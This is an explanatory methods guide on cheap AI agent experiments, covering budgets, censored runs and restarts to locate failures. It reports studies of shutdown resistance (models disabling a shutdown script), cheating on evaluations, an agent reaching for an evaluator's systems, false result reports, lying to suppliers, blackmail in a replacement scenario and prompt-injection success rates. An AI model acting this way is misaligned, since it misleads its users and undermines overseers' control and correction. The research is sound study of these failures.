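Suppose the newsletter's owner never saved the mailing tool's replies, so the false count of 140 could have come from a broken tool or from an agent that inflates its results. The owner expects a false report next Friday with a probability of 0.8 under either explanation. If one arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the owner learns nothing about the cause, and five more false reports wouldn't change that.

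The owner then repairs the tool, clears the agent's notes and starts again. The probability of a false report is now 0.1 if the tool was the problem and 0.7 if the agent inflates its results. A false report therefore multiplies the odds of inflation by seven, while an accurate one, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, multiplies the odds of a broken tool by three. If the owner had thought the broken tool three times as likely as inflation, a false report would change the odds to 7 to 3 for inflation, or a probability of 70%.

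The answer depends on probabilities that are judgements. If the repaired tool might still be faulty and 0.1 should be 0.35, the ratio drops from seven to two. The owner should therefore add these probabilities to the written predictions before the rerun. A second false report multiplies the ratio by seven again only if it comes from another fresh run with empty notes. If the old 140 had stayed in the notes, a false report would have been about as likely under a memory error as under inflation.

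A bizarre event can be almost worthless as evidence by this measure. Suppose an agent emails the FBI, and the chance of this is one in a thousand whether the agent is confused about a delivery or tends to overdramatize. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the email doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

### BioBlue and the agents that would not stop

In *BioBlue* (2025), independent researchers Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple numerical games. The goals were to keep one quantity close to a target, keep two quantities close to their targets, harvest food without exhausting the supply, and divide effort between two goals with diminishing returns. Each model played each game ten times, with 100 steps per run, and received its current state and rewards as text.

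Both models could usually manage one quantity. With two, they often let one grow without limit, even though the rewards penalised any excess. In one GPT-4o mini trial, both quantities were still close to their targets at step 41. From step 42 the model kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 above its target. In another trial the model added 15, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time.

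Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that the failures followed patterns and came after a period of success, while the context window was still far from full. That period varied a lot in length. In one trial of the two-goal game, GPT-4o mini abandoned one goal by the sixth step and was still ignoring it at step 100. In the trial with the accelerating additions, the second quantity was 287 too high before the acceleration began.

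Random choice at each step can't explain the behaviour, because a model choosing that way would not pick the same one-sided split for some 95 steps. But the model reads its earlier choices before making the next one, so those steps are better counted as one lasting change in behaviour. How often such a change occurs has to be estimated from the number of trials, and there were ten per model and game. The paper prints selected examples without failure counts, although the raw data, including successful trials, are public. The counts matter because three failures in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, while ten in ten would put it above 69%.

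The comparisons between games are more convincing than the examples. The same models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, and in the game with two goals they did notably better after an explicit hint to balance them. Random lapses would not obviously depend on how many things the models had to manage or on whether they got a hint.

It is less clear that the models were behaving like "runaway optimisers", as the paper puts it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. A model that keeps adding five will push a quantity up forever, whether it wants more or is only repeating itself. Even a rising sequence such as 15, 20, 25 is an easy pattern to continue. Both explanations predict these failures about equally well, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A game could distinguish them if the quantity drained steadily and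 the model's history showed it adding too little. A maximiser would start adding enough to push the quantity up, while a model copying itself would let it fall.

The paper's seven named patterns seem to come from reading the trials. They include accelerating growth, "needless oscillations" and a slight preference for one goal, and a list that broad will fit many imperfect runs. To confirm the main finding, a researcher could set a rule such as "more than 50 above the target for each of the last 20 steps" and then apply it to new trials. These would cost little to run because each reply is only a number or two.

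### More runs or longer runs

On a fixed budget, more runs usually provide better evidence of how often something happens, but only if each run is long enough for it to happen. The BioBlue trial that went wrong at step 42 would have looked perfect if it had been stopped after 25 steps, and so would a hundred runs like it. Stopping at 25 steps would still have caught the failure in the trial that went wrong at step 6.

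Short runs are also cheaper per step. If the scaffold resends the whole history at every step, the cost of a run grows roughly with the square of its length. Assuming each step adds the same amount of text, ten runs of 100 steps cost about as much as 155 runs of 25 steps. The advantage shrinks if the provider charges less for repeated text or the scaffold shortens the history.

The choice of model can matter even more. Andon Labs gives the cost of one simulated year as $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys nine runs with Sol, two with Opus or one with Astra. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 37%, 10% or 5% respectively. But nine runs of Sol would have given a false impression of Astra, because Sol lied to suppliers in the company's tests and Astra never did.

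A sensible plan is to start with two or three long runs to find out when trouble begins, then make many runs that go somewhat past that point. The newsletter agent's false count appeared in the third week, after the scaffold had shortened its history. At $20 a week, $240 pays for one run of 12 weeks, four runs of three weeks or 12 runs of one week. Four runs of three weeks would be best, because the one-week runs would probably all end before the scaffold shortened the history. Three-week runs would still miss failures that take two months to develop, so the write-up should state how long the runs lasted.

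Replaying from a saved point, as Petersson did with the radio station, avoids paying to rerun the early weeks each time. The saved points should come from several runs where possible. Five replays from each of five newsletter agents would be better evidence about newsletter agents in general than 25 replays from the one that happened to go wrong.

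## How a small budget changes the failures

A tight limit on money or tokens makes runs fewer and shorter, and it also changes how they fail. An agent with plenty of credit may fail by completing the wrong task, while the same agent on a small budget may run out of credit partway through the right one.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gives a small example from tests of a Qwen model that had to process many items at once. In the main tests, raising the model's output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens made invalid outputs much rarer, while accuracy among the valid ones stayed about the same. Many of the failures at the lower limit were therefore unfinished answers rather than wrong ones. To find out which failures a limit causes, a researcher has to raise it and keep everything else the same.

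### The same tasks with more tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as failures. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

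McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the comparison to other subjects. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. Models could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again.

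| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Runs without feedback that used up the raised limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
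| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.0% |

The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied a lot between models. The gains in programming were small partly because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A researcher who can afford only a million tokens per run is therefore working in a range where more tokens would still improve results substantially.

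McFadyen and colleagues let each attempt continue to the high limit, noted when it first reached its best score, and calculated the success rate at every smaller budget from the same runs. A small project can do this too, but the result shows only what an agent working under the high limit had achieved by each point. An agent that knows it has a small budget might work differently, as *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, notes of its own curves.

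*APEX-Accounting* (2026) used separate runs with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. At each step, the scaffold showed the model roughly how many tokens remained. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% at $1 and 55.2% at $50. At $1 it scored zero on 38.8% of tasks, more than three times as often as any other model tested. Fable's tokens are expensive, so a dollar buys few of them. Someone comparing models at $1 per task might therefore conclude that Fable was the least able, when it had the fewest tokens to work with.

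Comparing long and short runs within one experiment can make it seem that using more tokens lowers scores. At any fixed budget in the accounting test, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, because hard tasks take more tokens and still go badly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates higher compute use due to larger tasks from higher compute use due to more effort on the same task. Measuring the effect of a budget limit requires comparing the same task at different limits.

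How long a person would need for a task gives a rough idea of whether a limit is too low. AISI plotted human working time against the fewest tokens any agent had needed, for 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

AISI translates this into thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These examples rise faster than the formula allows, since even with b = 1 an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are best treated as orders of magnitude. They are also minimums, so a typical run will need more. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the limit was at least 30 million tokens.

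If a cheap model costs 50 cents per million tokens, the newsletter agent's $20 a week buys 40 million. That is probably enough to do work that would take a person several hours, so an agent that used up its credit on a ten-minute chore was wasting tokens.

### When more tokens do not help

HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual limit for all six models. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little where feedback is weak or missing. If so, a larger budget would help the newsletter agent more with checking its subscriber count than with attracting subscribers, since people may take days to respond to what it does.

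Most of the runs without feedback in the June paper ended with tokens to spare. The scaffold stopped a run when another language model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended between 65.5% and 100% of those runs, depending on the benchmark. More credit is unlikely to help an agent that keeps repeating its answer. A simple check is to divide the number of model calls an agent made by the number it was allowed, as *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) does to measure budget use. If the newsletter agent used 40% of its credit and stopped, a shortage of money is a poor explanation for its failure.

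A larger budget can also create failures. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The June paper's main results don't show this because they count each run's best submission. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), two of three 30-billion-parameter search agents also got worse when they could make many tool calls.

Beyond some point, starting again may be a better use of money than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long sessions with repeated independent attempts. At small budgets, several agents improved faster in long sessions than through independent attempts, but at the largest budget all of them improved more slowly. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, splitting the maximum budget among ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The ten-run figures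 count a task as solved if any run solved it, so achieving them in practice requires someone who can recognise the right answer.

### Runs with unknown outcomes

If a limit stops a run before its outcome is known, the run is censored, and it needs a different label from a run in which the agent gave up or wrongly declared success.

Suppose the newsletter's owner wants to know how often an agent reaches 25 subscribers. The owner plans ten runs and draws lots before they start to give five of them a total limit of $20 and the other five a limit of $60.

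| How the run ended | Five runs with a $20 limit | Five runs with a $60 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 25 subscribers | 1 (after $12) | 3 (after $15, $35 and $50) |
| Agent gave up | 1 (after $9) | 1 (after $30) |
| Hit the limit | 3 | 1 |

The success rate is 40% (4/10) if every run that hit a limit counts as a failure, and 67% (4/6) if those runs are left out. Both are poor estimates of what the agent can do with $60.

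A better estimate uses the runs that continued past $20 to stand in for those that could not. At the $20 mark, two runs had succeeded, one had given up and seven were still going. Only four of the seven had money left, so each of these four represents 7/4 of a run. Two of them went on to succeed:

estimated success by $60 = (2 + 2 × 7/4) / 10 = 55%

The estimate is still very uncertain, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. It also assumes that the three interrupted runs would have gone about as well as the four that continued, which is reasonable because the owner drew lots to decide which to continue. If the owner had instead given extra money to the agents that seemed to be doing well, the estimate would be too high.

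The Kaplan–Meier curve is a standard method for such data in medical research. At each event, it multiplies the share of runs that have not yet had the event by (1 − events / runs still under observation). *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which an agent's first "claim" ended its episode, and treats agents that had made no claim by step 20 as censored. The same method could estimate how many steps pass before a first false report.

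The method can mislead if the labels are wrong. The 55% estimate counts the two agents that gave up as failures. If the owner labelled them as censored instead, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of success by $60 would be 74%, because they would be treated as agents that might still have succeeded.

Comparisons of token use can also mislead when runs that hit a time limit aren't labelled. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, one agent's recorded token use fell when irrelevant faults made the job harder, because it often ran out of time before finishing.

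### Estimating success from short runs

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why a benchmark's success rate rises smoothly with the logarithm of the token budget. On an individual task, the logarithm of the number of tokens needed for success varies little between runs. The chance of success therefore stays low up to a certain budget and then rises steeply, along an S-shaped curve. Different tasks have their steep rise at different budgets, so the average over many tasks looks smooth. One common way to write such a curve is:

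chance of success by t tokens = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log t − m)/s))

Here m is the budget at which half the runs succeed, and s is the spread between runs. A run that succeeds after 400,000 tokens is evidence that m is near or below that point. If a run reaches a limit of a million tokens without succeeding, m may be higher, and we can include that run in the fit without counting it as a failure.

For a single task, ten runs of a million tokens are a poor substitute for one run of ten million. If the task usually takes about eight million tokens, all ten short runs will probably end without a result, and they will give little evidence of whether the model needs more tokens or can never do the task.

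Jorgensen and colleagues found that just 20 runs, limited to a million tokens each, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full test allowed more than 1,300 times as many tokens in total, with five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. But they also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from earlier results, so short runs are better for ranking models than for finding out what a new one can do.

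### Whether a cheap model fails like a strong one

Researchers with little money often test a cheap model and hope that a better one will fail in the same ways. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* allows a partial check of this. In it, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST, the list of 14 failure modes, to label 310 runs on ITBench, a test in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems.

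| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall on the task | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that the stronger model's failures are isolated, while a small early error in the weaker models leads to more errors. That is plausible, but Gemini also failed less often, and presumably on harder problems, so the comparison is between failed runs on different mixes of tasks. Gemini's average of 2.6 failure modes is also more than one isolated fault.

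The cheap model, GPT-OSS-120B, was useful for finding failures to look for in Gemini, but a poor guide to how common they would be. Approving faulty results was strongly associated with failure in both models, so someone who had tested only GPT-OSS-120B would have been right to worry about it. But they might also have spent weeks fixing a memory problem that Gemini didn't have. Gemini was also about a third as likely to describe one action and then take another (31% of runs, against 94%).

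Kimi K2 sometimes quit just before solving the problem and sometimes kept looping. It also repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, since rechecking a measurement is often sensible when repairing a system. The article's division of failures into fatal and recoverable ones is less reliable, because it puts incorrect verification in the fatal group at one point and in the recoverable group at another.

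Another way to save money is to run a quantized model, which stores its internal numbers with less precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) compared five small models at three levels of precision, using 30,000 answers to single questions, but did not test agents. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, but the kind of error seemed to change. In the smallest model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, skipped steps rose from 44% to 78% of wrong answers at the lowest precision, while errors in which one early mistake spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to almost none.

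The finding about spreading mistakes is weak because it depends on labels from a language model. Two people who labelled 300 answers agreed very well (kappa 0.906). Two passes by AI judges over another 600 answers agreed on 71.3% overall, but on none of the 36 cases of spreading mistakes. They agreed on 80.6% of the cases of skipped steps, so the rise in that category is more believable.

Oladri and colleagues also report that correct answers with incomplete reasoning became rarer in the two smallest models at the lowest precision, but their table of results does not support this description. One of the two affected models has 8 billion parameters, which makes it larger than two of the unaffected models, which have 7 billion. Nearly all the change in the 8-billion model had also already happened at the middle level of precision. Researchers should record a model's precision, because a compressed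 version may make different mistakes from the original even when it gets a similar score.

### Cheating and ability

Forgetting the conversation probably becomes rarer as models improve. Cheating, meaning the use of a forbidden shortcut, depends much more on how a company trained its model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to search runs on cybersecurity tasks for attempts to break the rules. All five models analysed made such attempts, and the rate showed no clear trend with ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

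The differences are much larger in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public safety tests from the security company Gray Swan. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and places open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

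Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an obvious choice for a small experiment. But a researcher who used one might see cheating every day and wrongly expect the same of Astra, which cheats in about one of every 125 attempts, going by the tracker's rate. A researcher who tested only Astra would probably see no cheating in 20 runs and might make the opposite mistake, recommending the same set-up to someone with a cheaper model.

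These rates depend on the test as well as the model. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the best score, cheating 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than Grok in both tests, but a researcher could not apply either test's rates to a newsletter agent. Some models also cheat less when told that they are in a benchmark, as in the LessWrong experiment with Fable 5.2, so a low rate in a test may not hold in ordinary use.

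Resistance to one kind of failure does not guarantee resistance to another. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that instructions hidden in material the agent was reading succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the same company as Argon, had one of the highest cheating rates.

Some failures may become more serious as models improve, even if they don't become more common. AISI warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one test that a configuration error had made unsolvable, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat might have been unable to attempt this. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30%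 of tasks, depending on the task set.

### What agent experiments cost

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, an average of $1.84 each. As of April 2026, testing one agent on all the airline tasks in TAU-bench cost between $0.31 and $180, and one pass through the general-assistant benchmark GAIA cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Changing the set-up around the model changed the cost of the same tasks by a factor of up to 33. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

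Long individual runs can be affordable. With its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. But costs are hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found large differences in token use between runs of the same programming task.

A low price per token doesn't necessarily make a model cheap to use. In *OpenRUA*'s robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the others. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high reduced the average cost per attempt from $11.80 to $10.00, while the success rate rose from 62.5% to 69.0%.

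Irregular proposes choosing a limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the limit is too low for most runs to finish, falls as more succeed, and rises when the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed. In the invented experiment with ten newsletter agents, stopping every run at $20 would have cost $176 for two successes, or $88 each. The five runs with a $60 limit cost $190 for three successes, or about $63 each. The higher limit is better value, and failures under it are less likely to be caused by a lack of money.

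### A budget experiment for about $200

Suppose the newsletter's owner has saved three runs at the end of their second week and wants to know whether a tight budget contributes to false reports. The owner can restart each run from that point and run its third week three times, once with a limit of $5, once with $20 and once with $40. That costs at most $195. A simulated mailing service should supply the subscriber counts, because real subscribers do not return to their earlier state when the agent does.

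The instructions, tools and model must stay the same across budgets. The owner also has to decide whether the agent can see its remaining credit. If it can, the experiment tests both the shortage and how the agent responds to knowing about it. If it can't, the $40 runs alone would show what had happened by $5 and by $20, so the money for the $5 and $20 runs could pay for more $40 runs.

False reports at $5 but not at $40 would suggest that the shortage of money matters, but three pairs of runs are too few to confirm this. If the limit made no difference and exactly one run in each pair contained a false report, the false reports would all fall in the $5 runs one time in eight. False reports at every limit would make a shortage of money an unlikely explanation, and the owner could stop paying for higher limits.

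The next step is to restart the run with a stronger model from just before a false report. If that model costs 50 times as much per step as the 0.4 cents in the newsletter log, ten steps cost $2 and five restarts of that length cost $10. The stronger model should get enough tokens to finish. If it gets only the same number of dollars as the cheap model, it may fail as Fable did with its $1 limit. The owner should also restart the cheap model five times from the same point. If the cheap model reports 140 subscribers in four of its five restarts and the stronger model does so in none, the failure probably becomes rarer with a better model, at least from that starting point.

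The stronger model would still read the cheap model's notes. If the word "target" has already disappeared from them, the restart tests only whether the stronger model notices the bad note. Restarting before step 398, when the scaffold shortened the history, would also test whether the stronger model writes better notes, if it writes its own summaries.

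## Rerunning to find the cause of a surprise

Restarts from before and after step 398 can also help locate the newsletter agent's failure. If most restarts from before that step end in an accurate report and most restarts from after it don't, something at step 398 made the difference. A researcher can also restart from the same point each time and change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, to find out whether it contributed to the failure.

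### Restarting a failed run from successive points

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to find where coding agents had gone wrong. At points along a failed run, they estimated what they call the prefix value:

V(t) = chance of success if the agent continues from step t with its remaining budget

V begins at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), and these losses add up to the whole decline.

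The main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and made eight attempts at each of 150 programming tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues took failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved between two and six times, since a run can't lose a chance of success that it never had. For each run, they did the following:

1. They started a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and repeated the recorded commands. If any output or changed file differed from the record, they dropped the run.
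2. They saved a copy of the container every five steps, and every ten after step 50.
3. They restarted the agent eight times from each copy, with the original history and fresh random choices, and counted how often it passed the task's tests.
4. Where neighbouring points differed by at least 25 percentage points, they tried the midpoint, and kept halving the gap until the drop lay between two consecutive steps.
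5. They raised the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop.
6. They looked for a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

In one run on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Of 32 restarts from just before the search, 9 succeeded, while none from just after it did. Searching for a file is not an obvious mistake, so someone reading the transcript would have had little reason to suspect that step.

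Early losses like this were common. In 35 of the 47 runs studied, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Four AI judges read the same transcripts and marked 162 steps as the first mistake in a run. Only seven of these fell on the largest drop, while 67 came earlier and 88 later, including 43 after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues also measured the chance of success on both sides of 95 marked steps and found no drop at 64 of them.

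A human annotator with a software background did only slightly better. The annotator read 30 of the failed runs without knowing how they had ended, and marked a mistake in 23. Two of the marks fell on the largest drop, three came before it and 18 came after. But the annotator raised far fewer false alarms, marking a mistake in one of ten successful runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in eight.

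The paper classes 81% of the AI judges' marks as symptoms, meaning places where a failure became visible after its cause. That figure is too high, because it includes marks on steps that came before the largest drop and lost the agent nothing. Only 54% of the marks came after the drop. Also, if an agent makes a plain error but usually recovers from it, a reader can fairly call the step a mistake even though it hardly changes the prefix value V.

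Even hundreds of restarts often cannot identify one step as the cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it identified the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. The shrinking step budget also matters, since 31% of the restarts ran out of steps. Restoring the full budget in ten runs left the largest drop within three steps of its original position in only six. A small project should therefore name a range of steps, such as "between steps 390 and 400", unless the drop is very steep.

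### What restarts cost

Each of these curves took 331 restarts on average, of which about 55 served only to test the judges. Skipping the extra restarts at the largest drop would have roughly halved that number, but the procedure would have found the exact step only 16% of the time.

The newsletter's owner can spend far less, because the failure appears soon after its suspected origin. Eight restarts from each of three points (just before step 398, just after it, and just before the report) would cost about $1 at 0.4 cents a step. Suppose seven of the eight restarts from just before step 398 give an accurate count, but only two of the eight from just after it do. If the step made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in 25, so the result would be decent evidence that the shortened history contributed.

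Restarts also have to allow for luck on the second try. If the owner corrects a note, restarts the agent and gets an accurate report, the agent might have produced one anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by also replaying the agent's original action, as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

Canale and Soulis studied agents working in a simulated back office. They had 13 models each propose a single corrected action for each of 62 failed runs, then ran five continuations with the corrected action and five with the agent's own action. The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. They had already discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because the outcomes changed too often when they replayed the agent's own action. A lone researcher who tries a correction only once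 could easily credit it with a success that replaying the original action might also have produced.

A correction can also work when it is made after the step where the failure began. Telling the newsletter agent at step 412 to use the mailing service's count would probably fix the report, even though the faulty note dates from step 398.

### When a restart does not restore everything

A saved state can be incomplete even when every run restored from it gives the same result. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The five restored runs always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5%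 of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. They did not measure whether such differences change what a model does. A small project can check for missing state by continuing one restored copy with the original actions and comparing the tools' replies with the log, since comparing the copies with each other isn't enough.

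Some environments won't replay at all. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because programs in the others printed values that changed each time. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that interface timing sometimes made replays drift from the saved run. Its researchers retried up to three times and excluded the runs that still failed. Excluding them is reasonable, but the remaining runs probably had less contact with changing websites and other people, so the findings may not apply to runs that had more.

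A restarted agent may repeat actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. If Bottleneck Labs had replayed Saul's last 12 hours with the real accounts, the app's testers could have received a second flood of messages. In the simulated back office, Canale and Soulis treat refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the final declaration of completion as irreversible. A researcher can list the irreversible actions in their own experiment and replace the tools that perform them with simulated ones before restarting. This replacement is itself a change, so the researcher should alter nothing else in the first restart and check that the failure still occurs.

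When even a simulation is impractical, the researcher can test a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes keeping all earlier steps fixed, editing only what the model sees at one point, and comparing its replies with and without the edit. No tool has to run. The newsletter's owner could send the saved prompt for step 413 to the model 20 times with "140 subscribers" in the notes and 20 times with "target: 140 subscribers", for about 16 cents. This tests the note's effect on the report but not on the agent's later actions.

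*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is an open-source tool that reruns a chosen step and measures how the outcomes change. It works with free models on the user's own computer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its developer has validated it only on two artificial examples.

### Changing one thing at a time

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to edit an agent's history: repair an error, attribute the same text to a different source, replace a passage with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error where there was none. Neutral text is also a useful control here. Restoring the word "target" makes the note longer, so adding a neutral word instead would test whether any edit to the note has the same effect.

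Changing one thing at a time can still miss a cause when an agent has several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. Files in the sandbox showed that the company's product helped a government track an ethnic minority. Kimi told the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically charged material cut this to 35%, while removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors cut it by only about ten points. The rate fell to about 3% only when several of these were removed together.

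A researcher who had removed only the legal concerns might have dismissed them as minor, although they may matter more when the ethical concerns are absent. Aditya and Gerson also warn that it is hard to know what an edit changes. For instance, removing the account of the surveillance removes a moral problem, a legal risk and an embarrassing fact about the company at once.

The same method can test whether a reason the model writes down affects its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where an AI facing replacement can blackmail an executive. They restarted the reasoning from individual sentences, 100 times each, and measured how the final decisions changed. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a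 larger effect on the decision.

This is good evidence that those sentences did not drive the decision, but weaker evidence that the models had no wish to survive. A motive could influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning, as planted hints sometimes do. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences they wrote and inserted usually had less effect than sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated. If an inserted sentence changes nothing, the reason may be that the model would never have written it.

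### The shutdown experiments

The best-known dispute over a one-factor change concerns models that interfere with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a few simple maths problems and a command line. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and continue. In Palisade's first experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

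*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with shutdown. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to. The wording and position of the instruction mattered, and models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message.

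Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the reasoning Gemini produced after the shutdown message. When Gemini had been told to allow a shutdown and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. This suggested that the prompt didn't make clear which of two instructions took priority. The team then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

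| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

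The 93% in the first row is Gemini's rate of non-compliance, not its rate of sabotaging the shutdown. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including submitting answers early or looking at a file. The precedence instruction and the wiping warning also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each version.

The clarified prompt gave shutdown priority, but it also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by stopping all tool use. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is a cleaner test, because it removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown without telling the model which to prioritise.

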